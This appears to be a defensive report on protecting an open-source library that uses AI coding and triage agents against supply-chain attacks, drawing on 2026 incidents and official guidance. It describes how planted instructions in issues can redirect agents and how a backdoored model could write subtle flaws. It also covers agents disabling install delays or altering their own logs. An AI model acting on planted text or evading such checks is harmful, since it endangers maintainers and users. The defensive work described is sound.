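A read-only triage agent may still pass on planted instructions in its summaries. To prevent this, a script can accept only a label from a fixed list and discard everything else the agent writes. A maintainer then decides which issues the coding agent should work on and describes each task in their own words. This takes time, and the coding agent will still read some outside text, such as the documentation of its dependencies.

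GitHub's permissions should enforce these limits, because a rule in the agent's prompt works only if the model follows it, and anyone who alters the harness can remove the rule.

### Pinning tools, and the tools they download

The maintainers can pin the scanner to the fingerprint of a version they have checked, provided that the installer compares the fingerprint with the code it receives. They also have to check what the scanner downloads. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) explains that some projects had pinned Trivy's scanning component correctly and were still exposed, because versions from before 9 April 2025 fetched a second component by its tag, and the attacker had moved that tag.

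Locked releases, which GitHub calls immutable, are a possible alternative to pinning, but the evidence from Trivy is weaker than it looks. The attacker moved every tag on the scanning component except 0.35.0, and GitHub's advisory says the lock protected that tag. Aqua Security agrees but also gives another explanation, that the attacker had used the code behind 0.35.0 as the template for all the other tags, and changing the latest release might have attracted attention.

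Pinning also stops security fixes from arriving automatically. Vishal Agarwal, a technology executive quoted by ReversingLabs, says that patching fast conflicts with pinning tightly, and that the right balance depends on what each dependency can reach.

### Waiting before adopting a new version

Many malicious releases last only a few hours, as those of Cline, Trivy and LiteLLM did. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* mentions a malicious version of the Nx Console editor extension that lasted 18 minutes. A project that waited a day before installing any new release would have avoided them all. In *Dependency cooldowns*, Datadog Security Labs recommends waiting a week, or at least a day, and says either would have stopped the malicious versions of Axios, a popular JavaScript library, from spreading.

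The JavaScript package managers pnpm and Yarn added a setting in September 2025 that delays the installation of newly released packages, and npm followed in February 2026. Socket's *npm Introduces minimumReleaseAge and Bulk OIDC Configuration* mentions that pnpm 11 waits a day by default. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*, traces the idea back to at least 2019, when the update service Depfu offered delays simply to reduce the number of pull requests. The setting also applies when an agent installs a package in the usual way, but an agent that can edit the settings file can turn it off.

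Delaying new package versions does not stop malware that stays inactive until the delay ends, which is why critics call delays security theatre, Socket reports. Induc, for example, went unnoticed for months. But hiding for longer takes more skill, and monitoring services such as StepSecurity's can inspect a package before anyone runs it. A better objection is that if everyone waited, fewer users would discover malware on the first day. FutureSearch found the LiteLLM malware only because it crashed a machine.

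Delays also hold back urgent fixes, so maintainers need a way to make exceptions. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Willison, 2026) notes that pnpm lets users exempt trusted packages. The delay offers no protection if attackers take over an exempted package, so it is safer to exempt one version than the whole package.

A delay might not have helped with Trivy's altered tags, because a tool that relied on their copied dates would have treated the malicious code as years old.

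### The route that has to stay open

The maintainers' own work reaches users through merged changes, so they can't close that route and can only check the changes that go through it. The AI reviewer can comment but no longer approve, and it reads its rules file from the main branch, so a pull request can't replace the rules used to review it. A maintainer who neither wrote the change nor asked an agent to write it must approve it.

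If the coding agent opens 40 pull requests a week and each takes 20 minutes to review properly, the eight maintainers will together spend more than 13 hours a week on review. Gumbley and Ryan warn of approval fatigue, when developers start accepting an agent's work without understanding it. Limiting how many pull requests the agent may have open at once is a crude but effective remedy, though it gives up some of the speed that made the agent attractive. A project with a single maintainer can't follow the rule without outside help.

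Changes to some files should get a second approval because even a small one can undo the other safeguards. These files include CI workflows, the manifest, install scripts, agents' rules files and the package manager's settings.

The Australian Signals Directorate's guide suggests that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Merging code into a popular library is probably high-stakes. If several agents share a model, their approvals amount to fewer independent votes than there are agents.

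### Requiring several rebuilders to agree

An attacker could still compromise the build machine, so the maintainers can ask outside organisations to rebuild each release from source before publication. According to GitHub's advisory, people who built Trivy themselves, including users of the official Homebrew package, escaped the March attack because the malicious code never reached the project's main branch.

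A *threshold rule* says how many rebuilders must get the same file as the project. Suppose an honest rebuilder fails to match an honest release 10% of the time, an attacker controls any given rebuilder with a probability of 1%, and all of this happens independently. Under a three-of-five rule, a malicious release passes only if the attacker controls at least three rebuilders:

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

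| Rule | Honest release blocked | Malicious release accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A single rebuilder must match | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Any one of five | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 20 |
| Any three of five | About 1 in 120 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| All five | About 2 in 5 | 1 in 10 billion |

For a project that publishes every week, the three-of-five rule would block a legitimate release about once every two years. Requiring all five to match would block about 21 a year, and would let any one rebuilder hold up an urgent fix, through malice or because its server is down.

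The probabilities are made up, and it is too generous to assume that rebuilders fail or are compromised independently. If the build isn't reproducible, all five rebuilders will probably fail together, so the maintainers have to make it reproducible first. An attacker who controls a build tool that the project and all five rebuilders download could get a malicious release past every rule in the table.

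When too few rebuilders produce a matching result, the maintainers must either delay the release or publish it anyway. A library can usually wait a day, so it makes sense to block the release by default. For an urgent security fix, two maintainers could override the block and publish their reasons. If they do this every month, they should repair the build or change the threshold, because people will stop taking the warnings seriously.

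### What each safeguard covers

The columns below show where a compromise begins. "Source" means malicious code already in the project's repository. "Prevents" means the safeguard closes at least one route from that starting point, not all of them.

| Safeguard | Planted text | Harness | Weights | Build machine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts and caches | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Untouched | Untouched |
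| Read-only agents, with limits enforced outside the harness | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Untouched | Untouched |
| Short-lived credentials in a separate job | Prevents theft | Prevents theft | Prevents theft | Prevents some theft | Prevents some theft |
| Tools pinned by content | Untouched | Prevents | Prevents a swapped file | Prevents | Untouched |
| Delay before new versions | Untouched | Prevents, if somebody notices in time | Untouched | Prevents, if somebody notices in time | Untouched |
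| Approval by another person | May detect | May detect | May detect | Untouched | May detect |
| Independent rebuilds | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Detects | Untouched |
| Diverse double-compiling | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Detects a corrupted compiler | Untouched |
| Machine-checked proof | Detects breaches of stated properties | Detects breaches of stated properties | Detects breaches of stated properties | Untouched | Detects breaches of stated properties |

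A model with a backdoor is the hardest case. Tight permissions can keep it from stealing credentials, but it can still write code. If it writes a subtle flaw, only the reviewer or a proof could catch it before release.

The safeguards do fairly well against the incidents of 2026:

| Incident | Would probably have stopped or exposed it | Would not have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Cline, February | A triager that can't run commands; a release job without a cache; for users, a one-day delay | Reviewing the source, which didn't change |
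| Trivy, March | Revoking every credential at once; for users, thorough pinning | Trusting version tags |
| LiteLLM, March | Scanning in a separate job; for users, a one-day delay | Reviewing the source |
| TanStack, May | A release job without a shared cache | Trusted publishing or provenance |
| Red Hat, June | Approval by a second person | Provenance or rebuilding |
| OpenAPI React Query Codegen, August | Letting only maintainers start a release; for users, a one-day delay | Trusted publishing or provenance |

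This test makes the safeguards look more effective than they are, because it is easy to choose the right one after an attack. It also includes only attacks that somebody discovered. Most of these were easy to notice, and none involved a model with a backdoor.

### Replacing credentials after a break-in

Prevention will sometimes fail, so the maintainers need a recovery procedure in advance. They should stop all releases and agents, save the logs, and list every credential that an affected job could have read, including any that the attacker doesn't seem to have used.

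They then have to revoke everything on the list before issuing replacements. Aqua Security disclosed the first Trivy break-in on 1 March and began replacing credentials, but the work took a few days, and some old credentials kept working in the meantime. GitHub's advisory says an attacker with a valid old token could have used it to read the new secrets as they arrived. Aqua Security's account says only that it missed some credentials. Either mistake could explain the 19 March attack. Revoking everything at once prevents both, but every automated job stops until somebody sets it up again.

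Aqua Security's next clean-up was incomplete too. The attacker returned on 22 March, published the Docker Hub images and made some of the company's internal repositories public. The Docker Hub credentials were separate from the GitHub ones, so the list has to cover every service where the project publishes.

Someone also has to confirm that each old credential no longer works. At Cline, trying the old npm token against the registry would have been a better test than looking at a list of active tokens.

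### Choosing a known-good point

The last safe version is the last one released before the attacker could have got in, which may be much earlier than the first malicious release. Cline was right to start its audit from the day it added its triage agent, almost two months before the malicious release.

GitHub's advisory is less strict. It recommends Trivy 0.69.2 as safe and shows users how to confirm that it was signed on 1 March, before the attack of 19 March. But the attacker had already stolen a powerful token on 28 February, so the signing date can't rule out tampering, though there is no sign of any. A match with an independent rebuild from reviewed source would be better evidence.

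The maintainers should rebuild from the known-good point on fresh machines with empty caches, since caches can still hold copies of malicious files after the registry has removed them. They should also check developers' computers. The malicious Trivy program installed a second program there that kept running and could fetch more code, so deleting Trivy was not enough.

Old releases may be hard to restore under their original names. GitHub was treating the attacker's altered tags as immutable, so the Trivy team couldn't reuse the names even after deleting the tags. The team had to publish the originals with a "v" in front of their names, and projects that used the old names had to update their workflows.

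### Which of the agent's changes to read again

The number of changes to re-examine depends on which part of the agent the attacker reached. Suppose the coding agent has written 480 merged changes in twelve weeks, and carefully re-examining each one takes 20 minutes.

| What the attacker compromised | Changes to re-examine | Changes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One issue | Those from sessions that read it | 9 | 3 hours |
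| The harness, in an update three weeks ago | Everything since the update | 120 | 40 hours |
| The model's weights | Everything the model wrote | 480 | 160 hours |

The maintainers can narrow the search only if they have records of the model, the harness version and the outside text behind each change. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide recommends logging which tools an agent used and what it retrieved. It also recommends preventing agents from writing to their own logs, since a compromised agent could otherwise hide what it did. Without such records, the maintainers may have to respond to one malicious issue as if the model itself were compromised.

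Reviewers rechecking a suspected agent's work should start with changes to workflows, dependencies, install scripts, logins and encryption, where a small flaw can do the most damage. Removing a change that nobody needs is often quicker than checking it. If the agent also reviewed other people's work, its approvals no longer count as evidence that the work is safe. The suspected model shouldn't do the second review, and the agent's saved memory and rules files should be restored to a version that people have read.

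Users need to hear about the problem before all this is finished. Robert writes in *Trivy act IV Aqua Security response* that Aqua Security's first advisories came quickly, but that really useful detail arrived only 13 days after the March attack. A thief could have used a secret stolen on the first day for most of that time.

### What official guidance asks of agents

The Australian Signals Directorate's guide covers most of the measures in the table. It recommends minimal privileges, credentials that expire when a job ends, approved lists of tools and versions, human approval for high-impact actions, and a way to return an agent to a known-good state. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data or systems. Taken literally, that advice would rule out giving an agent any part in publishing a popular package, and perhaps in writing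 it. Many of the projects in the incidents above had already used agents beyond those limits.

The guide recommends checking that outside components are up to date before using them, which could lead a team to install a malicious version within minutes of its release. A team can follow this advice and still wait a day or a week before installing a new version, as long as it makes exceptions for urgent fixes.

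The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has written less about agents that help to build software. Its *Secure Software Development Framework* (SSDF) has an AI supplement, but that supplement covers the development of AI models. *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), a draft of the framework's next version, adds a practice on robust and reliable updates. Another NIST draft, *DevSecOps Practices* (2026), promotes least-privileged access and presents AI mainly as a way to automate builds and deployment. This automation is useful, but it can also put another agent close to the release credentials.

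NIST plans more specific security controls for single agents and groups of agents. As of October 2026, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offered a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no finished controls for agents. (A September executive order told US agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

The guidance above refers to SLSA, a framework maintained by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Its levels apply to builds and source changes regardless of who wrote the code.

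Recovery has received more attention recently. Townsend (2026) describes in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* ten voluntary practices from NIST, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency, which cover recovery and reporting as well as prevention. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. This is a particular concern in a supply chain, where most victims never ran the agent and cannot see its logs. Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA issued further guidance in December on containing intrusions by AI agents more quickly.

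### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding, unlike the guidance above. It requires manufacturers of products with digital elements, including software, to consider security throughout a product's life. Most of the Act's duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), but its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that manufacturers must notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, provide more information within 72 hours and later submit a final report.

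Manufacturers must also take care that outside components don't compromise their products. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* confirms that this duty covers free and open-source components. A company that ships the example library would therefore have good reason to ask how its maintainers restrict their agents.

Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that a manufacturer must report a component vulnerability to the authorities only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. Otherwise reporting is voluntary, but the manufacturer must still address the vulnerability and tell the component's maintainers.

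It's less clear how the duty of care over components applies to a coding agent or a scanner, since neither is normally part of the finished product. The manufacturer is responsible for the product's security whether a person or an agent wrote the code. But a company could list every component it ships and still omit a scanner that can read its publishing token.
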